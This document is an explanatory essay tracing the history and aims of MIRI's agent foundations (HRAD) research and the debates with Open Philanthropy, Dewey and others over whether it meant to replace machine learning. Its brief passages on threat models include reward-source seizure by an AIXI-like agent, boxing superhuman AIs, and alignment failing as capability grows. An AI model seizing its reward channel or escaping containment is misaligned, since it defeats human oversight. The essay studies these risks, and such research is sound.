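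In an earlier post about Christiano's disagreement with MIRI, Taylor explained another reason he chose a different approach. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, so they are unlikely to invent techniques as effective as everyone else's. If a well-understood AI is much weaker than an opaque one, careful developers will lose to careless ones. Christiano therefore wanted to take whatever techniques worked best and find ways to align them with human values. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about this approach and pessimistic about the alternatives. According to Taylor, MIRI replied that unless researchers resolved their confusions about intelligence, nobody would have a good explanation of why an AI was aligned.

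### What MIRI thought machine learning could do

A commenter on Taylor's account, apparently Soares, argued that people who understood the core of good reasoning would be better equipped to design an AGI in which good reasoning happened "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". The commenter rejected the explanation that MIRI was looking for this core because it thought machine learning could not produce AGI. The commenter would have been less worried "by a decent margin" if developers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI, because then nobody could make a powerful system without first learning much of what they needed to align it.

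Taylor replied that she had meant only that the core had to appear somewhere in a capable system, even if its designers didn't understand it. The commenter found that plausible but wasn't relying on it. The worry, as in the 2014 agenda, was that people could build such a system without understanding it and would then find it much harder to align. On this view, MIRI needed to influence machine learning because machine learning might produce such a system.

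MIRI had expressed similar preferences elsewhere. In the 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy published, one speaker thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very different from what people would build if they thought about safety from the beginning. In an October 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without "new paradigms that are more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He described the systems that people could align as a small region in a vast space of possible designs, and said most of MIRI's work was meant to give the field ideas that would draw research toward that region.

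MIRI's undated research page *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* gives "precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms" as an example of approaches that people can make transparent. For safety reasons, MIRI preferred an equation defining general intelligence to a "poorly-understood code kludge".

MIRI still wanted AI systems to learn human values from data, according to the same research page, though someone who read only these passages could easily conclude that it wanted to abandon machine learning. In his Google talk, Soares added that developers should be able to "crack open the hood" and check whether the goals inside the system matched the ones they were training it toward. That would require a different kind of learning system.

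If every AGI developer had adopted the paradigm MIRI was looking for, it would have displaced the usual method of training a large network and accepting whatever reasoning emerged. In 2017 that method was already a large part of what people meant by machine learning. So critics who said MIRI wanted to replace machine learning were exaggerating an aim its researchers really had.

MIRI's results were further from replacing machine learning. Its main theoretical advance of 2016, logical induction, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The researchers explained it with an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Roughly, the algorithm has to set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can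 make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Soares was very pleased with logical induction, which he thought made serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five big problems he had named the year before. He also said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems and was not very useful on its own. In 2016, MIRI was producing theory that it hoped would eventually help steer the field.

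### The expert reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, wanted to know whether this theory was worth funding. It arranged reviews of five papers and results on agent foundations from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part, along with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

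According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, the advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research, and the consensus was that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the research "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the program could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well. One outside reviewer called a result about a theorem prover that reasons about itself "an important milestone".

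Soares thought two of the papers were badly suited to the review process. They showed that two simple approaches to logical uncertainty were hard to combine. This result had helped lead to logical induction, but the proofs were fairly easy. He had warned Open Philanthropy that he saw only an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would judge one paper good on its own, and a 20% chance for the other. The reviews are therefore better evidence about the papers than about logical induction, which MIRI released later. But the advisers' doubts about deep learning applied to the whole program.

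Soares also blamed himself for some of the confusion. Open Philanthropy had asked him which specific failure an AI would exhibit if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. He had tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way.

### Dewey's assessment

In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of HRAD. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for it. In the version he found most convincing, people who design an AI without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake in an advanced system is likely to be catastrophic. Dewey also compared HRAD to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

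He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and other existing theories were unsatisfying, but he doubted that HRAD would produce something developers could use. He called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach". He thought MIRI wanted a set of axioms for each aspect of reasoning that described it completely and that people would accept because the axioms, or their consequences, were desirable in themselves. Ideally, these sets would fit together into a full description of an AI pursuing a goal, leaving aside efficiency.

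Dewey knew of no one who had used such a description to fix or prevent a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was much less than MIRI was promising. He also suspected that a correct description might not help. For example, if a neural network learns to predict its inputs, a theorist might be able to describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff's theory of prediction and still have no idea how it works or when it will fail.

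In his section on whether HRAD would apply to advanced AI, he gave an estimate of 25%, with a question mark. He also noticed that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even thoughtful ones who cared about the risks. Given both concerns, he saw about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research.

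That condition mattered because Dewey thought another approach was about 75% likely to be more promising. This approach would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He quoted Christiano's argument that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing them. An AI that was roughly right would also ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it could correct its remaining errors. Dewey admitted that little work had been done on this approach and that it might be much harder with systems far more powerful than people. After comparing the approaches, he lowered his estimate for HRAD to about 10%.

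Even so, Dewey wanted to fund some HRAD research, because few others would do it if MIRI stopped. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million in October 2017.

### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's version of the case "a decent summary" but corrected the part about minor mistakes. He meant early design decisions that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the programming language C with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs still had security holes because of that decision decades later.

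He expected any large program to have plenty of trivial flaws, and did not think that AGI code had to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe" to be worth running. If a careful team made a serious mistake, he thought the AI would most likely not work, though the team might also see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it. These views are clear evidence against the strong form of the proof claim. In the October 2016 session he had also doubted that developers would be able to prove anything substantial about how well an AGI would work in practice, though he expected some decent statistical guarantees.

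Soares wanted theory that would help with many kinds of failure at once. Any system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so he thought understanding it would help developers see how such a system reasons and what it is trying to achieve. He used probability theory as his example, as he had in *MIRI's Approach*. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods without deriving whole systems from axioms, and he hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used.

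Dewey and Soares partly disagreed about the program's aim. Dewey described a search for complete axioms, while Soares compared his aim to the way researchers already use probability theory. Soares was unsure whether they had misunderstood each other or disagreed about how much principled justifications help in practice. Dewey's reading had some basis, since the "fully naturalized AIXI" that Soares had hoped for in 2015 would have closely resembled a complete description of an ideal agent. But neither described HRAD as an attempt to abandon machine learning.

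Dewey and Soares's other disagreements were about how useful HRAD was. Dewey thought that training AI on human reasoning could probably achieve most of what HRAD was meant to, while Soares knew of no other research that could make up for a lack of progress on HRAD. They may also have disagreed about whether HRAD's concepts would fit the first advanced systems, though Dewey wasn't sure how much their views differed.

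The answer depends partly on whether MIRI could influence how AI was built. Much of Dewey's confidence that HRAD would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the systems of 2017. MIRI was trying to bring about that change, and its theory would apply if developers built AI around it. But a small institute can't redirect a field unless many people in the field adopt its ideas, and Dewey had found few AI researchers interested in HRAD.

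## 2018 to 2020: Deconfusion, and a separate search for alternatives to current machine learning

In 2017 Soares could not tell whether he and Dewey disagreed about HRAD or had misunderstood each other. The next year MIRI tried to explain the program again, in a fictional dialogue, a series of posts and a long statement of its plans, the *2018 Update* (2018). Soares and his colleagues wrote in the update that solving problems like those in the 2014 agenda would not directly tell anyone how to build a well-aligned AGI. They wanted to resolve their own confusion about ideas such as "alignment" and "AGI", so that future developers would have a clear view of the problem.

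The statement also described newer research, which MIRI mostly kept private. This research aimed, in part, to find an alternative to the method used to train neural networks. Anyone who confuses the two programs can easily conclude that HRAD was an attempt to replace machine learning.

### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion. Soares loosely defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. If infinity were an ordinary number, he could subtract it from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞ and get 8 = 0. In his view, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this. By the age of twenty, he was not as good a mathematician as they were, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians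 had worked out.

He judged MIRI's results the same way. He wrote that before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now people could. He cared more about that than about any theorem in the paper. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and he didn't expect them to.

This partly answers Dewey, who had looked for someone using a theory like AIXI to fix a problem in a real AI system. If the immediate aim is clearer concepts, that test comes too early. But that aim leaves outsiders with little to test. Soares conceded that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

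Yudkowsky's 2013 comparison with perfect chess had already made much the same point as the 2018 statement. MIRI still hoped that clearer concepts would affect how people built AGI. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future to what researchers could do now. It argued that the developers of the first AGI would need to choose designs that let them explain what problems each part of their system was solving. MIRI did not expect people to be able to align most other kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. It hoped to help with the choice of design by studying gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making. Deconfusion was therefore compatible with the weak form of the replacement claim.

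### The rocket comparison

Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about flying to the Moon, but have not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso, a sceptic, questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. The institute has the same initials as MIRI, and most of Alfonso's mistakes are ones that people had made about MIRI.

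| In the dialogue | In MIRI's research | The misreading that Beth rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Firing a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever | Tiling agents, which approve successors like themselves | The agents in the papers are designs for a real AI. |
| Studying cannons because people already have mathematics for aiming them | Using formal logic because it comes with tools for reasoning about proofs | MIRI expects real AI systems to run on formal logic. |
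| Adding up many tiny vectors | Logical uncertainty | MIRI expects a nearly finished AI to fail because it lacks this one technique. |
| Proving where a rocket would go in a perfect vacuum | Proving theorems about idealised agents | MIRI wants mathematical certainty that a real AGI will be safe. |

Alfonso complains that the cannons sound like "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", a play on "good old-fashioned AI", which means systems that reason with symbols and rules that people have written. Beth answers that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, and adds, "We really, really know that." She studies the cannonball problem because she can't solve it, and anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy.

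Beth uses the vectors because she keeps needing to work out a position from a changing acceleration. She can add up a rocket's small movements over many short intervals, and she has noticed that the total approaches a limit as the intervals get shorter. Readers will recognise that she is inventing calculus. Alfonso imagines pilots in distress because their vectors aren't tiny enough, and Beth tells him he is drawing "much too straight a line" between her mathematics and future rockets.

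Beth says that no theorem will ever make her feel sure where a real rocket will end up. But if someone could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and have some chance of getting there. She wants such a proof to raise the chance of success from roughly 0%, not from 99% to 100%.

She then nearly repeats the slogan Muehlhauser used in 2013. She says a rocket might work if people can reason rigorously about why it should work in principle, but with anything less it "definitely won't work in real life". Yudkowsky had replaced proof with rigorous reasoning, and Beth asks only for a sketch of how a simplified rocket would move. Even under the best conditions, she gives a design that seems extremely solid about an 85% chance of working. This standard is much more modest than a proof of safety, but "definitely" is no better supported here than it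 was in 2013.

The dialogue does less to answer the replacement claim. Beth is glad that other people work on aerodynamics and agrees that engineers will design the rockets. But she suspects that the fins that steer an aircraft will stop working at high altitudes, so engineers can't count on correcting a rocket's course in flight. Someone who thought this about machine learning would want developers to change their methods.

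### Where the comparison is weak

Readers of the dialogue know about gravity and calculus, so they can already tell that Beth is on the right track. Nobody knows whether AI has an equivalent of calculus, or whether decision theory and tiling agents would lead to it. Beth admits that her own questions may turn out not to matter, but this is hard to believe when the reader knows the physics. One defender wrote that the dialogue was meant to show how MIRI thinks about its research, not to argue that MIRI is right. The dialogue is good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought the research was for, but very weak evidence that it would succeed.

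A reader who reviewed the story in January 2020 objected that it doesn't explain why anyone must solve the problem in advance. Engineers whose rocket misses the Moon can learn from the failure and launch another. The usual reply is that a misaligned AGI may leave nobody to try again, but nothing in the story corresponds to that. The reviewer added that a sceptic could accept the danger and still prefer to experiment with AIs slightly smarter than people, kept behind barriers that only a far smarter AI could be expected to break.

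The same reviewer thought the comparison overstated how useful theory would be. People who can launch a rocket and predict its path know most of what they need to reach the Moon. But an AGI's behaviour depends on its perceptions and goals as well as how it makes decisions, and a theory of good decisions doesn't give anyone control over the goals. HRAD leaves the choice of goal open by definition, so the objection is fair if the comparison is meant to cover HRAD alone. The reviewer mentioned MIRI's other research, on goals and on getting an AI to accept correction, but expected little from it.

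Another commenter pointed out that a rocket's parts keep the same functions throughout the flight. A self-improving AI would be more like a rocket that used its own exhaust to melt down and remake its parts mid-flight. This difference is a serious flaw in the comparison, but it makes MIRI's problem harder than Beth's and gives researchers more reason to study how an agent can trust a changed version of itself.

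Quintin Pope has a broader objection to Yudkowsky's comparisons of AI to fields such as rocket science. According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he also thinks machine learning is unlike computer security, because a system in training doesn't work against its developers as an attacker does. He considers raising children an important analogy for training. If he is right, developers can rely much more on correcting a system while it learns, as Alfonso hopes to do with his fins.

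The dialogue also put some people off. It left one reader, who was just learning about MIRI's work at the time, less convinced of the agenda's value. This reader expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the dialogue's spaceplane engineers and found Taylor's 2017 account of HRAD far clearer and more persuasive.

### Embedded Agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a more direct explanation in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which first appeared as a series of posts in 2018. One of their two example agents, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like him.

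Emmy "is playing real life". Because she is part of the world she wants to change, she is smaller than it and can't store a complete, accurate model of it. She can alter herself, and her own parts may come to work against her. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. They introduce their subject as "four ways we don't currently know how it works".

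Decision theory, embedded world-models and robust delegation (creating a smarter successor that will help) cover the HRAD topics of 2014 and some of the agenda's work on learning values and accepting correction. Demski and Garrabrant added subsystem alignment, the question of how Emmy can avoid creating parts of herself that pursue their own goals. This resembles the main worry in Taylor's account.

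The "five-and-ten problem" shows what Demski and Garrabrant mean by a gap. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10, but it is surprisingly hard to write down a general way of reasoning that makes it do so. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. To work out how much it would expect to get from taking the $10, standard probability theory tells it to calculate

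P(gets a given amount | takes $10) = P(gets that amount and takes $10) / P(takes $10).

The bottom of the fraction is zero, so the calculation has no answer.

An agent that uses logic can do worse. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with, so that in fact U = A. The agent searches for a proof of what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Now consider this statement, S:

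(if A = 5, then U = 5) and (if A = 10, then U = 0)

The second half looks absurd, but the agent can prove S:

1. Suppose S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then has $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It has not taken the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
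4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would be worthless, but the statement it proved is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

Some repairs work in simple cases. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and acts on what they show, will take the $10 here. But if its surroundings are harder to predict, the shortest proof may be misleading. Making the agent uncertain about its own action doesn't reliably help either. An agent that almost always turns left might think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to go badly, and so would keep turning left. Making the agent try each action occasionally can teach it what the actions lead to, if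 it meets similar situations often enough.

People take the $10 without difficulty, so they must have some workable way of thinking about actions they won't take, and nobody can yet say exactly what it is. Demski and Garrabrant were not warning that future AIs would pass up money. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which concludes the original series, they worried that developers would build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts. They wrote that they were mostly not trying to connect particular problems to particular failures of AI, and that they were "certainly not" imagining that people would write future AI systems in second-order logic, a formal language more expressive than the one in the tiling paper.

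That is clear evidence against the strong form of the hand-coding claim, but it doesn't show that developers need the missing concepts. Demski and Garrabrant noted that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of this, and they left the long argument about which insights AI requires for another time.

### An explanation that arrived late

Some people who had followed MIRI for years understood its purpose only after reading these pieces. One forum member wrote that they first properly understood why MIRI studied decision theory and tiling agents when they read the rocket dialogue. They had once believed that MIRI was working on specific failures it expected in AI systems. By the time they read the dialogue they had gradually stopped believing this, but had replaced it only with "I don't understand why MIRI is doing what it's doing".

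Another member had learned little from the dialogue because they had already picked up the same ideas from "random comments buried in threads". The first member had probably read those comments too, and quoted one by Soares. The explanation had been public, but the first member hadn't fully understood it without an example of what such research looks like.

In the 2018 statement, Soares accepted some of the blame and apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him and how the result reduced that confusion. He knew of no AI venue for papers that mainly reported a small reduction in confusion. When he talked to people who had tried to infer his motives from the papers, he repeatedly found "deep misunderstandings". A MIRI staff member made a similar admission in 2021.

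### The search for new foundations

MIRI began its newer research in 2017. Its strategy post that year described very preliminary work that MIRI would not publish before the end of the year, partly because it might bring AGI sooner. By November 2018, MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stayed inside the institute unless someone decided to release them. MIRI gave no technical details of the new work but listed some themes, including "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to machine learning based on gradient descent.

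Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, θ, and a formula L(θ) measures how badly it does on its training examples. The training program repeatedly makes the change

θ → θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. The same procedure works for an enormous range of tasks. But it takes account only of the error, so it can produce a very capable network without telling anyone how the network reaches its answers.

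MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly as machine learning but produced systems that people could understand and align. It wasn't trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, and it didn't expect its methods to classify pictures of cats soon. It also ruled out a return to good old-fashioned AI. It hoped to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent without abandoning "subsymbolic" processing, in which individual steps need not stand for anything a person could name. Its programmers tested their ideas in code, much of it written in Haskell.

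This is the best evidence for the strong form of the replacement claim, that MIRI aimed to replace machine learning with another way of building AI. That aim goes well beyond supplying concepts to people who train neural networks. MIRI thought that an AGI built on principles similar to those of 2018 systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if other researchers made those systems much more robust.

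However, gradient descent is only one way for a machine to learn, and nothing MIRI wrote about the new foundations excluded learning from data. MIRI was also less committed to a replacement than the phrase "entirely new" suggests. In a footnote to the 2018 statement, it allowed that the easiest way to build an AGI that people can align might be derived from deep learning. Soares wrote that if AGI was already close, most of the potential benefit of MIRI's work would come from applying it to systems based on deep learning.

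He used two comparisons to explain what success might look like. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with a lower and an upper limit, so a number between 4 and 9 has a square root between 2 and 3. It shows how large an error could be, but doesn't make computers faster. Work like that would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI could publish it freely. Probability theory, by contrast, helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI kept its research secret partly because its ideas might turn out to be like probability theory, in which case they could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

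### How the work ended, and whether it was part of HRAD

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published that December, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. One problem was its slow progress, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He wanted projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI systems built on "alignable foundations". Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

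That wish confirms that MIRI's leaders seriously aimed to replace the usual foundations, at least for the first AGI, between 2017 and 2020. It is much weaker evidence about HRAD. In 2018 MIRI wrote that its earlier problems remained a major focus and that researchers were studying them "in parallel" with the new directions. MIRI also separated the two in a later account of its strategy, where it dated its focus on agent foundations from 2013 and said its primary focus shifted in 2017 to "engineering-heavy" research.

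The two programs did have a lot in common. The new directions came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who had all worked on HRAD, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner around 2015. MIRI called the new work "quite contiguous" with its agent foundations research. While concentrating on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. So the 2017 research shows what leading HRAD researchers wanted to do with a better understanding of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the earlier papers were attempts to design a substitute for gradient descent. Logical induction, the best-known result of that period, was not a method for training AI systems.

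Secrecy made the two programs harder to tell apart. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Its publications that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation, and Evan Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which covered the leading ideas for aligning systems based on existing methods. Outsiders could read about these projects in detail, but knew the search for new foundations only from short descriptions.

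A forum member took the 2020 announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations and embedded agency. The member explained that they had used "agent foundations" to mean any research into the basic nature of agency, which could include both programs.

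The employee thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name. "Agent foundations" can sound like the groundwork for an agent that somebody intends to build, whereas MIRI wanted to understand the components of agency, such as reasoning, planning and self-modelling. The employee added that the first AGI systems almost certainly shouldn't be "agentic" in every sense, and that nobody should build an open-ended optimiser before getting a lot of practice with more limited systems.

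## 2021 to 2026: Later accounts of the program and the disagreement that remains

MIRI gave up its search for new foundations in 2020, but people kept arguing about the purpose of the older mathematics. In 2021 a forum member wrote, admitting some hyperbole, that much of HRAD seemed to require people to restate every philosophical problem connected with alignment in mathematical terms and then implement the answers. The writer thought that if AGI was going to come from neural networks, researchers needed to align neural networks rather than find a way to write down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch.

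Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, replied that HRAD "has always been about deconfusion", though he agreed that MIRI "did a terrible job of articulating this". By his account, the researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AGI and had immediately run into awkward problems with self-reference and with reasoning about actions an agent won't take. They wanted to resolve these quickly and return to the sketch. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that this had seemed like the kind of obstacle a textbook from 200 years later would deal with in one line.

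The critic had also thought MIRI was working more on a perfectly rational AGI than on an aligned one. Bensinger answered that nobody can achieve perfect rationality, and that rationality alone can't ensure good results because it helps an agent pursue almost any goal. He hoped that people who were less confused about reasoning could steer toward kinds of AGI that are easier to align. Developers might be able to see what problems such a system was working on, check that it wasn't using computing power on anything else, and limit how much thinking it put into a task. He didn't expect the methods for doing this to look like decision theory, but he thought people still confused about decision theory would have trouble finding them.

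The word "always" fits Yudkowsky's comparison with perfect chess in 2013 and Soares's 2015 essay, but not the early hope that real AIs would prove their own rewrites correct. In Bensinger's account, the researchers wanted to return to sketching an AGI. He also thought that aligning AI built by existing methods looked as hopeless as writing down a perfect AGI, and he placed himself well toward the "novel AI" end of the range, though not as far as in 2015. His reply is therefore good evidence against the strong form of the replacement claim and fairly good evidence for the weak form.

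### Four arguments for the same research

In 2022 Rice and Manheim tried to sort out why people supported HRAD at all. They collected four arguments from papers, forum posts and conversations:

- Incidental utility: HRAD teaches people something useful for safety. Wei Dai, for example, thought that work on decision theory could show how an AI might fail because it makes decisions in a flawed way. Someone can accept this and still think other research is more valuable.
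- Deconfusion: People have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are so confused about agency. HRAD could fix this without ever producing a precise theory.
- Precise specification: HRAD can produce a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: HRAD can produce a theory exact enough to forecast roughly what any agent will do, even one whose workings nobody understands.

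Precise specification and prediction are special cases of deconfusion, since anyone with a theory that made them possible would be much less confused. Rice and Manheim called a theory "precise" if people can build further theories on it. Their example was economics, where a fully precise theory would start with one person's preferences and lead through trade and markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a good analogy, which is useful for the case at hand but can't support further theories.

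MIRI researchers had made the deconfusion argument repeatedly. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that any technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that the complicated parts of a solution would not carry over to real AIs. In 2018 Demski wrote that he didn't think there was a true rationality "out there in the world", or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people use such words to describe, and safety work seemed fairly hopeless while he was. His explanation suggests that he was not planning to write out the one ideal mind as a program.

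There was less evidence for precise specification. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but he didn't necessarily mean that he was working toward it. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 that success in AGI would take enough mastery of rationality to build "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands", but he was describing what it takes to create any AGI, not a plan for a safe one.

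Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute it to HRAD's supporters. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, did make it, comparing the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics instead, but in practice they couldn't predict much of interest that way.

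The four arguments bear on the three claims about MIRI very differently.

| Argument for HRAD | Hand-coding claim | Replacement claim |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | No support | No support |
| Deconfusion | No direct support | Fits the weak form, if clearer concepts lead developers to choose other designs |
| Precise specification | Close to the weak form | Fits the weak form, and permits a different way of building at least one AI |
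| Prediction | No support | Counts against it, because the theory would also cover trained neural networks |

None of the four requires a proof that an AGI is safe. Rice and Manheim mention guarantees of alignment only as one way a better understanding of agency might help.

They also wrote out the case for making HRAD a priority as a logical formula. With letters for its parts, it is

M and not L and (I or (F and U) or R).

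M means that AI safety matters, and L means that research on the safety of machine learning is likely to succeed. I means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. F means that people can find a precise theory, U means that they could use it to align an AGI, and R means that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

The critics disputed different parts of the formula. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected F because he expected MIRI's theories to always remain relatively imprecise. Rejecting F does not rule out I, and he argued separately that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real AI system to help. Dewey mainly doubted U, since he suspected that a complete description of good reasoning would take too many resources to apply. Anyone who accepts L can stop there. Richard Ngo raised a difficulty outside the formula, that research on machine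 learning can also make people less confused, so deconfusion does not by itself favour MIRI's topics.

Dai worried instead that HRAD might speed up AI in general and leave less time for safety, and he gave this as a reason he had stopped his own work on decision theory. His objection makes sense only if the theory is useful to people who build AI, so his reason for opposing the research was nearly the opposite of Dewey's.

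### What Yudkowsky asked for in 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He began by denying that he was asking for "provable" alignment, an exact match to human values, or certainty that an AI wouldn't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He wrote that anyone who claimed he wanted more than that "has failed at reading comprehension".

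The 2022 message is Yudkowsky's plainest rejection of the strong form of the proof claim. However, it describes what would have satisfied him when he thought people were on course for near-certain extinction. In January 2005, he had wanted a model of the AI that put essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes. He may have lowered his standards since then, so the message cannot settle what he had hoped for earlier.

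The list also shows what sort of knowledge he thought was missing. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice. With it, he thought, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He took his example of such an idea from neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a fixed function, and for decades most designers used a sigmoid, such as

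σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

To train the network, the computer works backwards from the output and multiplies by the slope of this function at every layer. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so ten layers shrink the training signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, leaving aside the network's weights. The function that replaced it, max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. Yudkowsky feared that people would build the first dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids and, because the mistake would be fatal, have no chance to learn from it.

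An idea like max(x, 0) is nothing like a proof of safety, and it came from the field that MIRI had supposedly wanted to replace. Yudkowsky still doubted existing methods, however. He argued that developers can train an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, and that good behaviour learned at that stage may not survive a large increase in ability.

Some followers were still unsure of the program's purpose. In another discussion that year, a reader supposed that the core of MIRI's strategy was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and that logical induction and the new decision theories supplied the technical framework. A MIRI employee answered that the research was not about that proposal. The employee said MIRI thought the first AGIs should do only the limited tasks needed to end the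 immediate danger, after which humanity could take its time over harder questions about values. Logical induction, the employee added, might be an idealised version of some part of general problem-solving, regardless of the problem.

Yudkowsky added that it would be much harder to train a dangerously intelligent system to follow extrapolated volition than to train it to accept correction. Both answers fit the 2014 agenda, in which HRAD left the choice of goal open. They also count against the idea that the mathematics was a notation for writing down human values.

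### The dispute over "glass-box agents"

Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, described MIRI's old aim in *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025) while explaining how his own differed. He usually builds an abstract model of a superintelligent agent and asks what it would do. For instance, he concludes from the mathematics of AIXI, without anyone needing to build it, that such an agent would probably seize control of whatever supplies its reward.

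Wyeth had noticed a different attitude among researchers close to MIRI, who wanted a theory that someone could eventually run as a program. He thought this was because, as he understood it, "MIRI intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory". A glass-box agent is one whose reasoning its makers can inspect. Wyeth hoped the people still pursuing something like this plan would succeed, although he doubted that glass-box learners are necessarily safer and thought it would be hard to overtake deep learning.

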